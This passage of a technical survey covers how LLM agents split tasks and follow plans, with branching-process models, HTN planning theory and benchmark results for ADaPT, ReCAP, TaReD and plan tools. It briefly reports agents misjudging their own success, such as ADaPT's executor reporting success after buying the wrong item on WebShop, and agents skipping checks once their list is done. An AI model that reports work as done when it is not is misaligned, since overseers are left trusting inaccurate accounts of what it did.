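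A simple case shows how large that chance can be. Suppose that a finished task creates two new tasks with probability *q* and otherwise none, so *m* = 2*q*. Let *x* be the probability that a list with one task eventually runs out. This happens if the task creates nothing, or if it creates two tasks and the work from both runs out:

$$x = (1-q) + qx^2.$$

For *m* above one, the relevant solution is $x = (1-q)/q$. At *m* = 1.2, *x* is two-thirds, so a single task has a one-in-three chance of leading to endless work. A list that starts with five tasks has an 87% chance.

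Even when *m* is below one, the average number of tasks can be a poor guide to the size of a single run. In the same example at *m* = 0.95, the average is 20 tasks, but slightly more than half of all runs end after the first task, and the standard deviation is about 89. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies branching theory to trees of agents and also notes that an actual tree can be much larger than the expected one. A harness therefore still needs a budget when *m* is estimated to be below one.

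Real task lists break several assumptions of the model:

- **Duplicates.** BabyAGI added a second task about rain to its weather report. Duplicates increase the count without adding to the work that the goal requires. If the agent recognises and deletes them, *m* falls. Deleting a quarter of new tasks before starting them would lower it from 1.2 to 0.9.
- **Reprioritising.** In the model, the order of tasks doesn't affect the total. In practice, an agent with *m* above one can still reach its goal if it does the necessary tasks first and stops with only optional ones left.
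- **Shared context.** Tasks aren't independent when they depend on the same facts. If the agent discovers that the new database handles dates differently, it may have to add a task to every branch at once.
- **A constant rate.** The application contains only so many scripts that use the old database, so the agent should eventually stop finding them. Optional improvements have no such limit.

There appears to be no published estimate of *m* for agents' task lists. The nearest figures are for subagents. Of 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions that Rong He examined, 7.8% started a subagent, and none of those subagents started their own. But an agent can add dozens of tasks to its list without starting a subagent, so these figures don't imply that *m* is low.

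Researchers could estimate *m* from logs of plan-tool calls by dividing the number of tasks added after the first list by the number finished. If the agent starts the migration with five tasks, adds the report script and finishes all six, the estimate is one-sixth. Researchers would also have to include runs that hit a budget limit, because leaving those out would make the estimate too low.

### Limits on depth

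Recursive agents often have a limit on depth, meaning how many levels of subagents can exist below the main one. The harness in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a default limit of three. This rules out an endless chain of subagents, but the tree can still be large. If every task has four children and the tree has three levels below the root, the total is

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85.$$

If an agent splits every task into ten, a depth limit of three levels below the original task still allows 1,111 tasks, counting the original. A depth limit also doesn't prevent an agent from starting one batch of subagents after another at the same level. According to *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), Claude Code created an average of 134 subagents per hard task in LoopsBench, a benchmark of long coding jobs, with an average peak of about 25 running at once.

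To control the total, a harness needs a limit on tasks, tokens or minutes for the whole tree. Not every developer sets an effective one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 68 confirmed agent loops without an effective bound.

### Whether a plan exists

Researchers studied how tasks split into smaller tasks long before language models. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, people specify in advance how tasks can split, and a program searches for a plan. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) distinguishes primitive tasks, which the program can carry out directly, from abstract tasks, which it has to split. A method is a rule for replacing an abstract task with a network of smaller tasks, some of which may have to be done before others. Methods can have preconditions.

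In the migration, "Move the orders" would be an abstract task. One method might be to stop the application, copy the table and switch over, with the precondition that users can tolerate an outage. Another might be to run both databases for a while. Running the copying script would be a primitive action, possible only if the new table exists. The planner starts with an abstract task and applies methods until only primitive actions remain. It has a plan if it can order those actions so that each is possible when its turn comes.

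*A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) uses the term "plan existence" for the question of whether any such plan can be found. In 1996, Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that plan existence is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can give a correct yes or no for every HTN problem in finite time. A program that tries longer and longer decompositions can eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may search forever if none does.

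The difficulty comes from combining methods that can repeat without limit with tasks whose actions can interleave. Methods work like the rules of a grammar, which replace a symbol with a string of symbols that may include the original. Two abstract tasks can each generate a string of letters from a different grammar, one action per letter. Preconditions can force the tasks to take turns, so that the second must match every letter from the first. A plan then exists only if the two grammars can generate the same string, and no program can decide that for every pair of such grammars (called context-free).

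Several restrictions make plan existence decidable. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) and *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) describe the main ones:

- **Total order.** Every method puts its subtasks in a fixed sequence, so the actions of two tasks can't interleave. The problem can still take exponential time.
- **Acyclic tasks.** No task can lead back to itself, so each one splits only to a finite depth and the planner has finitely many decompositions to check.
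- **Regular tasks.** Each network contains at most one task that still needs splitting, and its place in the order is fixed. The planner never has two unfinished decompositions to coordinate.
- **No abstract tasks.** The planner only has to put a given set of actions in a workable order.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to a language-model agent, which can invent a new way to split a task at any point and doesn't have a complete description of what its actions will do. But some harness features resemble these restrictions. A depth limit keeps decomposition finite, as acyclic tasks do, and a flat list that the agent works through in order resembles a total order. Even so, gaps or errors in the planner's methods and action descriptions can make its answer wrong. If the descriptions leave out the nightly report script, for example, the planner can find a valid plan that still breaks the reports.

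## Experiments on ways of splitting a task

An HTN planner can split a task only in the ways that people have written down for it. A language model can invent a split whenever the harness asks for one, so the designer of an agent has to choose when to ask. Take an ALFWorld chore, putting a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. Prompted agents approach it in three main ways:

- Splitting first: the model writes a complete plan before acting, perhaps to search the countertop, the cabinet and the drawer, wash the mug and put it on the desk. The agent then works through the steps.
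- Splitting on failure: the agent attempts the whole chore, and the model splits it only if the attempt fails. The agent then treats each part in the same way.
- Splitting down to actions: the model keeps splitting the next part of the chore until that part is a single action, such as opening the cabinet.

The experiments in this section use prompts and ordinary code, without training the model to delegate. Their results vary widely, perhaps partly because their compute budgets differ. A method that makes more model calls has more chances to correct a mistake and may score higher for that reason alone.

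### Splitting on failure

The early form of splitting a task after failure is now mainly of historical interest. In *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), one model serves as both executor and planner. As executor, it acts in a ReAct loop and ends by outputting "task completed" or "task failed". After a failure, it acts as planner and writes a plan, typically of three to five steps, joined by AND or OR. For example, "find a mug" might become "find a mug on the countertop OR find a mug in the cabinet", and the agent then opens the cabinet only if the countertop has no mug. The model handles each step in the same way, splitting it further after a failure, up to a maximum depth.

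The researchers tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, on a simulated online shop called WebShop, and on TextCraft, a game of Minecraft recipes whose ingredients may need crafting too. These are the success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Plan first, then execute | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| ReAct with retries | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
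| Reflexion (retries after writing notes on the failure) | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The budgets were reasonably fair. ReAct could take three times as many steps as a single ADaPT executor run. ADaPT made about as many model calls as the two methods that retry, so extra calls don't explain its lead over them. ReAct and the plan-first agent often used fewer calls than they could have, because they had no way to continue after a failure. Each result comes from a single run.

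ADaPT's weak point is that the executor judges its own success. On WebShop, the self-judged success rate was more than 30 points above the actual rate. ADaPT splits a task only when the executor reports failure, so if the executor buys the wrong sofa and reports success, the task never goes to the planner.

### Splitting down to single actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAP*, took a different approach, in which the model writes a list before acting but commits only to the first item. In outline:

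```
solve(task):
    ask the model for its reasoning and an ordered list of subtasks
    while the list is not empty:
        if the first subtask is a valid action:
            perform it and add the result to the context
        otherwise:
            solve(first subtask)
        add the task, the latest reasoning and the
            remaining subtasks to the context again
        ask the model to revise the remaining list
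    return to the parent task
```

Here is how the mug chore might go. Each row shows the list after the model's latest revision.

| Current task | List | Outcome of the first item |
|---|---|---|
| Put a clean mug on the desk | Find a mug; clean it; put it on the desk | Not a single action, so the model splits it |
| Find a mug | Go to the countertop; take the mug | The countertop has only bread |
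| Find a mug | Go to the cabinet; open it; take the mug | The cabinet is closed |
| Find a mug | Open the cabinet; take the mug | There is a mug inside |
| Find a mug | Take the mug | The agent has the mug |
| Find a mug | Empty | Return to the parent task |
| Put a clean mug on the desk | Clean the mug; put it on the desk | Not a single action, so the model splits it |

The second row leads to the most important revision. The original list assumed a mug on the countertop, so when the agent sees only bread, the model replaces the rest of that list without changing the plan above it. When the agent returns to the main chore, the harness restores the two remaining items, cleaning the mug and putting it on the desk, and the agent completes them in the same way.

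Two other prompts handle exceptions. If the model proposes an invalid action, the harness returns an error with the remaining list and prompts the model for a correction. If a list runs out, the harness prompts the model to say whether the task is complete. The model then either adds more subtasks or returns an empty list, which ends the task. The same completion signal is used at every level, and nothing outside the model checks it.

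ADaPT runs each part in a separate context and passes little between them. In ALFWorld, a new executor run receives the last successful action but no account of earlier failures. ReCAP keeps everything in one conversation, typically limited to the latest 64 exchanges plus the opening prompt. Older exchanges drop out, but the harness keeps restoring the relevant list.

### What the extra planning bought

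Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task. They used GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-4o on the other benchmarks. Robotouille is a simulated kitchen. In its asynchronous version, food takes time to cook, and the agent should do other work in the meantime. In FEVER, the agent checks claims against Wikipedia.

| Benchmark | Steps per task | ReAct (%) | ReCAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
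| FEVER | 1–10 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| ALFWorld | 4–25 | 84.0 | 91.0 |
| Robotouille, synchronous | 10–57 | 38.0 | 70.0 |
| Robotouille, asynchronous | 21–82 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5–257 | 39.6 | 44.8 |

ReCAP's advantage was largest in the kitchen, where ReAct often got stuck. If a lettuce was on the cutting board, for example, ReAct might stack an onion on top, remove it and stack it again until the run ended. ReCAP returned to the parent task, revised the list and moved the lettuce.

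The SWE-bench result is harder to interpret because the two methods ran in different harnesses. ReCAP ran in a modified version of SWE-agent, while the ReAct score came from a public leaderboard entry for mini-SWE-agent. The five-point difference could come from the harness as well as the splitting. ReCAP also worked differently on this benchmark, giving tool calls priority over splitting.

In the kitchen and household tests, all agents had the same limit on actions, but ReCAP made additional model calls to split tasks and revise lists. Running all 134 ALFWorld chores cost $37.89 with ReAct and $118.40 with ReCAP, about $80 more for roughly nine more completed chores. On one cheeseburger recipe, ReCAP averaged 75 model calls and $7.77 per run; there is no matching figure for ReAct. Fresh attempts might have helped ReAct with the lettuce, though longer runs might not have. The experiment didn't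 include a baseline that spent the same amount on retries.

### Splitting first or when needed

In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, ADaPT, which splits tasks when needed, beat the plan-first agent by 25 to 28 points on all three benchmarks. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on difficult tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications with 457 tools. ADaPT completed 46.7% of tasks, while Plan-and-Solve, which writes a full plan and then executes it, completed 29.3%.

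But the plan-first agents in both comparisons had little or no chance to revise their plans. ReCAP also writes a list before acting, and it beat ADaPT by 70% to 40% in the synchronous kitchen and by 53% to 14% in the asynchronous one. This comparison is also imperfect, because the methods share information differently and ReCAP's developers had to adapt ADaPT to the kitchen themselves. Together, the results are stronger evidence against fixed plans than against early planning.

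It is also unclear whether splitting a task after a failure still works better than not splitting it at all. With GPT-3.5, ADaPT scored 28.3 points higher than ReAct on ALFWorld. With GPT-4o, ADaPT scored two points higher than ReAct in the synchronous kitchen but ten points lower in the asynchronous one. On AppWorld, ReAct completed 51.3% of tasks, 4.6 points more than ADaPT.

The later tests used different tasks and came from teams promoting rival methods, so they can't establish that better models caused the change. That explanation is plausible, though, because a stronger model can recover from more errors within a single ReAct run, which leaves fewer failures for splitting to fix. One of Prasad and colleagues' tests is consistent with it. When they gave the executor worked examples for each type of ALFWorld chore, ReAct improved from 43.3% to 56.7% and ADaPT from 71.6% to 79.8%, so the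 gap narrowed by about five points.

### Matching the parts to the tools

An agent can split a task sensibly and still lack the tool for one of the subtasks. When there are 457 tools, describing them all in the prompt takes up space and makes the right one harder to pick out, but choosing a small set in advance risks leaving out a tool the agent will need later. Mao and colleagues estimate that such omissions blocked 12% of tasks and accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

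TaReD instead arranges the tools in a tree. Before the experiments, Codex grouped them into 137 categories using their public documentation, and a program checked that every tool appeared exactly once. During a task, the agent starts at the top of the tree and opens only the branches that look relevant. It uses the categories to choose the subtasks, splits any that are still too complex, and reads a tool's exact parameters only just before calling it.

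Suppose the goal is to find a project deadline in an email and add it to Todoist, a to-do app. The tree has separate branches for reading email and creating Todoist tasks, so the agent makes one subtask for each. It records that the Todoist subtask needs the date from the email, and passes on only the date. If the email subtask fails, control returns to the parent task, where the model can revise the plan.

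TaReD completed 69.3% of the AppWorld tasks. The paper's claimed gain of "up to 40 percentage points" is over Plan-and-Solve, the weakest baseline. The gain was 22.6 points over ADaPT and 18.0 over ReAct. The reported percentages are all consistent with a sample of 150 tasks, and the team used a single random seed. At that sample size, ReAct's 4.6-point lead over ADaPT could easily be due to chance, but TaReD's 18-point lead over ReAct probably isn't.

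The baselines all had to work with a set of tools chosen in advance, so Mao and colleagues also tried different ways of supplying tools to TaReD:

| Tools available to TaReD | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios with every variant completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A set chosen in advance | 51.3 | 32 |
| Short descriptions of all 457 | 52.0 | 22 |
| A chosen set that the agent can extend | 58.7 | 42 |
| The tree of categories | 69.3 | 48 |

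With the set chosen in advance, TaReD completed exactly the same share of tasks as ReAct, so recursive splitting alone didn't improve the completion rate. It did raise the share of scenarios with every variant completed from 26% to 32%. The larger gain came with better access to tools. The experiment didn't include a ReAct agent that could browse the same tree, so it doesn't show whether the splitting was necessary.

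All the methods had a limit of 600 seconds and 100 steps per task. This prevents TaReD from winning by running much longer, but the methods could still differ in cost because browsing the tree can take extra model calls. Mao and colleagues don't report the total cost of any method.

### Splitting a long input with code

In ADaPT, ReCAP and TaReD, the model has to write out each subtask. This is impractical when a job requires the same small operation on thousands of lines. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) instead had the model write code that creates the subtasks.

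The harness stores the user's whole input as a variable in a Python session. At first, the model sees only a brief description of the input, such as its length and opening characters. It then writes code to search the input, split it and send pieces to other model calls. For example, a short loop can send questions in batches of 100, store the labels that come back and count them. Results stay in Python variables, and only a shortened version of any printed output enters the main model's context. The run ends when the model marks an answer or a variable as final.

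The researchers varied the recursion depth. At depth 0, the model can use code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls. At depths 2 and 3, the models it calls can have their own Python sessions and make further calls, much like recursive agents.

The experiments covered four kinds of task. CodeQA contains questions about software repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of the input and combine the results, while OOLONG-Pairs requires the same for nearly every pair of entries. In this table, GPT-5 was the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. Scores are out of 100.

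| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the improvement came from keeping the input outside the context. OpenCode did about as well by reading the input from a file. Sub-calls mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every line. Without them, the system scored below plain GPT-5 on OOLONG, because code can search for keywords but can't reliably classify a question by its meaning.

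The experiment measured costs but did not give each method the same budget. At depth 1, the average question cost between $0.11 and $0.99, depending on the benchmark. The average on OOLONG was $0.43, compared with $0.14 for plain GPT-5. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median plain run, but a few very expensive runs raised the average. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the average was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab leave the problem of runaway sub-call costs to future work.

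### The right size of a part

How much a task needed to be split depended on what the model could already do and on the task's structure. When Prasad and colleagues gave the ALFWorld executor examples of only basic skills, such as picking up or heating an object, it completed 3.3% of chores alone and 41.7% with ADaPT. In TextCraft, ReAct completed 26.9% of recipes with two levels of crafting and 1.8% of those with three, while ADaPT completed 78.2% and 38.7%. ADaPT's successful runs used an average of 1.9 levels of splitting on the easier recipes and 2.8 on the harder ones, roughly matching the number of crafting levels.

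Parts also have to be small enough to execute. On the cheeseburger recipe, Zhang, Chen and colleagues limited how many levels ReCAP could use when splitting the task. Its success rate was 0% with two levels, 10% with three, 60% with four, 70% with five and 80% in the original version. With too few levels, the model had to choose actions for subtasks that were still too broad. The test covered only one recipe, so it doesn't show that more levels always help.

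Deeper recursion sometimes hurt Qwen3-Coder, an open model that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab compared with GPT-5. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised its BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 68.0 but lowered its OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread when the sub-calls also have to write code. Qwen3-Coder also split tasks too finely. It could make hundreds or thousands of sub-calls for a simple question where GPT-5 made about ten, even though its prompt included a warning to group work into larger batches. In one run, it assembled the right answer in a variable, repeated the work five times and then returned a wrong answer.

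Where the model split a problem also affected its score. LongCoT-Mini is a set of problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 alone solved 26.0% of the mathematics problems and 40.4% of the computer science problems. Run as a recursive language model, it solved 5.6% and 11.0%. Hints on how to split the problems raised the recursive system's scores to 32.0% and 46.0%. In chess, recursion raised the score from 36.6% to 93.0% even without hints, but the recursive system could run code, so some of that gain may have come from ordinary programs rather than from splitting the problems.

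Splitting therefore helped most when a job was too long or complicated for one run and the agent could easily combine the results. It added little to short jobs, and it hurt when the model separated parts that depended on each other or made errors in managing the parts. A reasonable rule is to make each task as large as the model can reliably complete with the tools it has. In the database migration, the agent might convert all the simple account queries in one task and handle the date calculations in a separate one.

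## Experiments on whether a written plan helps and is followed

An agent can keep the parts of a job in its reasoning or write them down as a list. In two studies from 2026, researchers tested what the list adds. In one, they removed the plan tool from a coding harness to see what changed. In the other, they compared the plans agents wrote with the actions the agents then took.

### Switching the plan tool off

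Fan and colleagues ran their harness with and without `update_plan`, the tool that stores the plan so that the harness can show it before every turn. In the runs without it, they also removed the planning instructions and reminders but changed nothing else. The models could still plan in their reasoning, so the experiment measured the effect of storing the plan and showing it repeatedly, not of planning in general.

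They tested Nvidia's open Nemotron-3 models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. Each model made one attempt at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In each cell, the first figure is without the plan tool and the second is with it. Costs are averages per task.

| Model | SWE-bench solved (%) | SWE-bench cost ($) | Terminal-Bench solved (%) | Terminal-Bench cost ($) |
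|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 → 25.2 | 0.02 → 0.09 | 9.0 → 13.5 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 → 44.0 | 0.25 → 0.34 | 28.1 → 28.1 | 0.38 → 0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 → 65.8 | 3.31 → 2.33 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 2.52 → 2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0 → 68.6 | 4.65 → 3.14 | 39.3 → 37.1 | 3.71 → 2.22 |

Of the eight differences in success, only the weakest model's gain on SWE-bench was statistically significant. That model solved 58 more issues with the plan tool. The two strongest models solved about as many issues with or without the plan tool, but it cut their SWE-bench costs by about 30%.

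These results don't rule out a real loss from the plan tool. The 550B model solved ten fewer issues with the tool than without it. If outcomes with and without the tool differed on 60 issues (an assumed number, for illustration), the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of one. Terminal-Bench has so few tasks that only a large difference could have been statistically significant.

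### How the weak model gained

To find out why the results changed, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the SWE-bench runs as finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, checking the fix or something else. Three people independently labelled a sample, and their labels matched the model's about 94% of the time for both benchmarks combined.

Without the plan tool, the 30B model stopped within five turns in half of its runs and made no edit to the code in 68.6% of them. With the tool, the median run lasted 40 turns, and 27.8% of runs ended without an edit.

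The plan tool doesn't seem to have improved the edits. Runs that included an edit solved the issue 43% of the time without the tool and 35% of the time with it. The additional runs that reached an edit with the tool may have involved harder issues, so the lower rate doesn't mean that planning made the edits worse. These results suggest that the tool helped mostly by keeping the model working long enough to try an edit.

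A simple reminder to continue might have had the same effect as the plan. The plan usually contains unfinished items, so showing it before each turn also reminds the model that work remains. Fan and colleagues removed the list and the reminders together. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a third version with a reminder to continue but no list.

With the 120B model, by contrast, the share of runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4% when the agent had the plan tool. So a plan tool doesn't reliably prevent an agent from giving up, even when the model is far from the strongest.

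### Whether the missing checks were waste

The strong models almost always edited the code, with or without a plan. The plan tool shortened the median SWE-bench run from 108 turns to 74 for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly because the models checked their work less after the edit. Fan and colleagues call the skipped checks redundant.

The success rates mostly support them, since dropping so many checks changed few outcomes. But both strong models did slightly worse with the plan tool on both benchmarks. If the 550B model's two-point loss on SWE-bench is real, the longer runs without the tool cost about $49 for each additional issue solved, compared with an average of about $5 per solved issue. That is poor value on a benchmark, but it might be worth paying for a database migration that could corrupt customer records.

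Fan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 identify the first stage at which each unsuccessful run went wrong. Failures at the checking stage hardly changed, but this doesn't confirm that the checks were unnecessary, because a run counts as a fixing failure if the agent writes a faulty fix and then fails to test it properly. Failures at the fixing stage rose with the plan tool, from about 93 to 111 for the 550B model and from about 87 to 95 for Mistral. Some of these runs might have succeeded with more testing. The increase could also be due to chance, or to how GPT-5.5 separated bad fixes from edits in the wrong place, which became less common for the 550B model.

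The plans may have caused some of the reduction. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what coding agents work out before writing code with what they should have. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to edit, but only 41.6% of those about constraints and how to validate the change. Codex and OpenCode had the same weakness. An agent that considers the job finished when its list is complete can easily skip any check missing from the list.

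*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also tested waste more directly, by deleting it. A model marked wasteful passages in the agent's own output, and the researchers removed them and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate didn't change. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, removing such passages after the first turn lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%. The experiment removed text rather than checks, but it shows that something that looks wasteful can still affect the result.

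### Four planning modes

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models followed their plans, which Fan and colleagues didn't. It defined four planning modes, shown here with the ALFWorld chore of putting a clean mug on a desk.

| Mode | How it works | The mug chore |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | The agent writes a full list and never changes it | Go to the countertop, take the mug, wash it, put it on the desk |
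| Sequential | The agent does one step, sees the result and can revise the rest | The countertop is empty, so the next step becomes trying the cabinet |
| Hierarchical | A main agent splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers | One worker finds the mug, one washes it and one puts it on the desk |
| Search | The agent writes up to four rival plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best run | One plan starts at the countertop and another at the cabinet |

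They then compared three conditions:

- **No plan.** The agent works in an ordinary ReAct loop.
- **Plan as text.** The model picks a mode and writes a plan, which goes into the prompt of the same ReAct loop. Nothing makes the agent follow it.
- **Enforced plan.** The model picks a mode, and the software runs a separate program built for that mode. In hierarchical mode, for example, the program itself sends out the subgoals in order.

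The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Besides ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, the researchers used two benchmarks of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. They ran most conditions three times with different random seeds.

### How often the declared plan survived

For the plan-as-text condition, Oota and colleagues wrote a program to check whether the agent kept to its plan. The program removes steps that don't describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step to something the agent did. A run passes only if every remaining step has a match and the matches come in the planned order. Extra actions in between are allowed.

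The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, by the number of steps in the plan. Each range goes from the lowest percentage among the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
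| WebArena | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

Across all plan lengths, the pass rate ranged from 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench to 67.9% for DeepSeek on WebArena. The abstract gives a range of 22–45%, which leaves out WebArena and doesn't fit Gemma's result on SWE-bench. The paper attributes WebArena's higher rates to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but its table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7, similar to those for the other benchmarks.

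Longer plans would fail this test more often even if agents were equally likely to follow every step, because the probabilities multiply. An agent that follows each step with probability 0.8 would follow a whole three-step plan 51% of the time, a five-step plan 33% and a nine-step plan 13%. The Mind2Web results are close to this pattern, so they can be explained without assuming that agents follow each step less reliably as plans grow. The pass rate falls faster on ALFWorld, perhaps partly because of its limit of 24 actions per task. An agent that has to search several places can run out of actions before it finishes a long plan.

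### What enforcing the plan gained

According to the abstract, enforcement nearly doubled the success rate on ALFWorld, from 0.48 to 0.92, while SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.36 to 0.44. Both pairs are DeepSeek's results. The higher figures come from running every mode on every task and reporting the best one, so they aren't what DeepSeek achieved when it picked the mode itself. The full comparison, in percent, is:

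| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, model's choice | Enforced, best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
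| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference, while the specialised programs helped every model. It's less clear that they helped by making agents follow their plans. Predefined mode enforces plans most strictly, because the agent can't change anything, but it raised DeepSeek's success rate only from 48.0% to 55.6% on ALFWorld and from 36.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench. Gemma gained far more on ALFWorld, going from 15.3% to 51.5%, but it had done very badly in the ordinary loop without a plan.

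The SWE-bench results are even harder to explain by plan-following. Hierarchical mode did best there, yet DeepSeek completed only 16% of the steps in its hierarchical plans and Qwen 27%. Almost none of their runs completed the whole plan. The program kept the steps in order, but the agents reached their limits before doing most of them. Hierarchical mode makes more model calls and generally uses more tokens than the ordinary loop, which may account for some of its lead.

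The quality of the plans doesn't explain the results either. A separate model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's plans in the plan-as-text condition scored 2.84, as high as in any other condition, but that condition had the lowest success rate. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and success was never above 0.18.

### Extra attempts in search mode

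Search mode has an advantage because it tries a task several times (3.35 on average) and keeps the best run. To see how much this mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the ordinary loop without a plan three times per task and had the same kind of judge pick one run. The judge couldn't see whether a run had succeeded.

| Benchmark and model | One plain run (%) | Best of three plain runs, picked by the judge (%) | Search mode (%) |
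|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 79.6 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 57.7 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9 | 30.4 | 29.6 |

On SWE-bench, extra attempts explain all of search mode's gain over a plain run. On ALFWorld they explain only part of it, probably because rival plans make the agent look in different places, while a plain agent may repeat the same unsuccessful search. WebArena is in between, because search mode beat the control, in which a judge picks one of three plain runs, but averaged nearly four attempts itself. At least one of DeepSeek's three plain runs succeeded on 59.4% of WebArena tasks, slightly more than search mode's final score, so the judge often had a successful run available and didn't pick it.

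Search mode also depends on the agent being able to start again after each attempt. ALFWorld allows this by resetting the house, but an agent migrating a live database would have to try each plan on a separate copy.

### Choosing a mode

The models weren't good at picking a mode. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek would have scored almost 20 points higher by always using search than it did with its own choices. Oota and colleagues write that this happened with every model and benchmark, but their results show that Gemma's choices on WebArena scored 43.2%, compared with 37.8% for the best single mode.

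To test whether the choices were related to the tasks, the researchers shuffled each model's choices randomly among the tasks. The models' actual choices scored between 2.5 points worse and 0.9 points better than the shuffled ones, which is within the range of chance. Letting the model reason before it chose didn't reliably help. Eight worked examples raised DeepSeek's ALFWorld score from 65.6% to 81.2%, but the gains elsewhere were much smaller.

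This may matter less than it seems, because there is little evidence that individual tasks need different modes. DeepSeek would have scored 95.3% on ALFWorld if it had always picked a mode that solved the task when there was one, but that score counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Running search mode three times solved 97.8% of tasks at least once. A developer could therefore test the modes on a sample of tasks and use the best one throughout, without asking the model to choose.

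### When an agent should leave its plan

Oota and colleagues' order check does not distinguish sensible revisions of a plan from faults. In the database migration example, it would fail an agent that skipped "Create the new tables" because it found that the tables already existed, as well as one that skipped "Run the tests" because it had lost track of the list.

The check is especially unsuited to sequential mode. In that mode, the agent may revise its remaining steps, but the program compares its actions with the original plan, so an agent can follow the mode correctly and still fail the check. DeepSeek chose sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld chores, so this could affect much of the result. The check has a similar problem with search plans, since an agent that finds a tomato in the fridge has no reason to carry out its alternative plan for a tomato on the countertop.

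People also found it hard to judge whether the agent had kept to its plan. Two annotators who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The program agreed with each of them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. The program's check is good enough to show that agents often depart from long plans, but its exact percentages are unreliable and don't show how many departures were mistakes.

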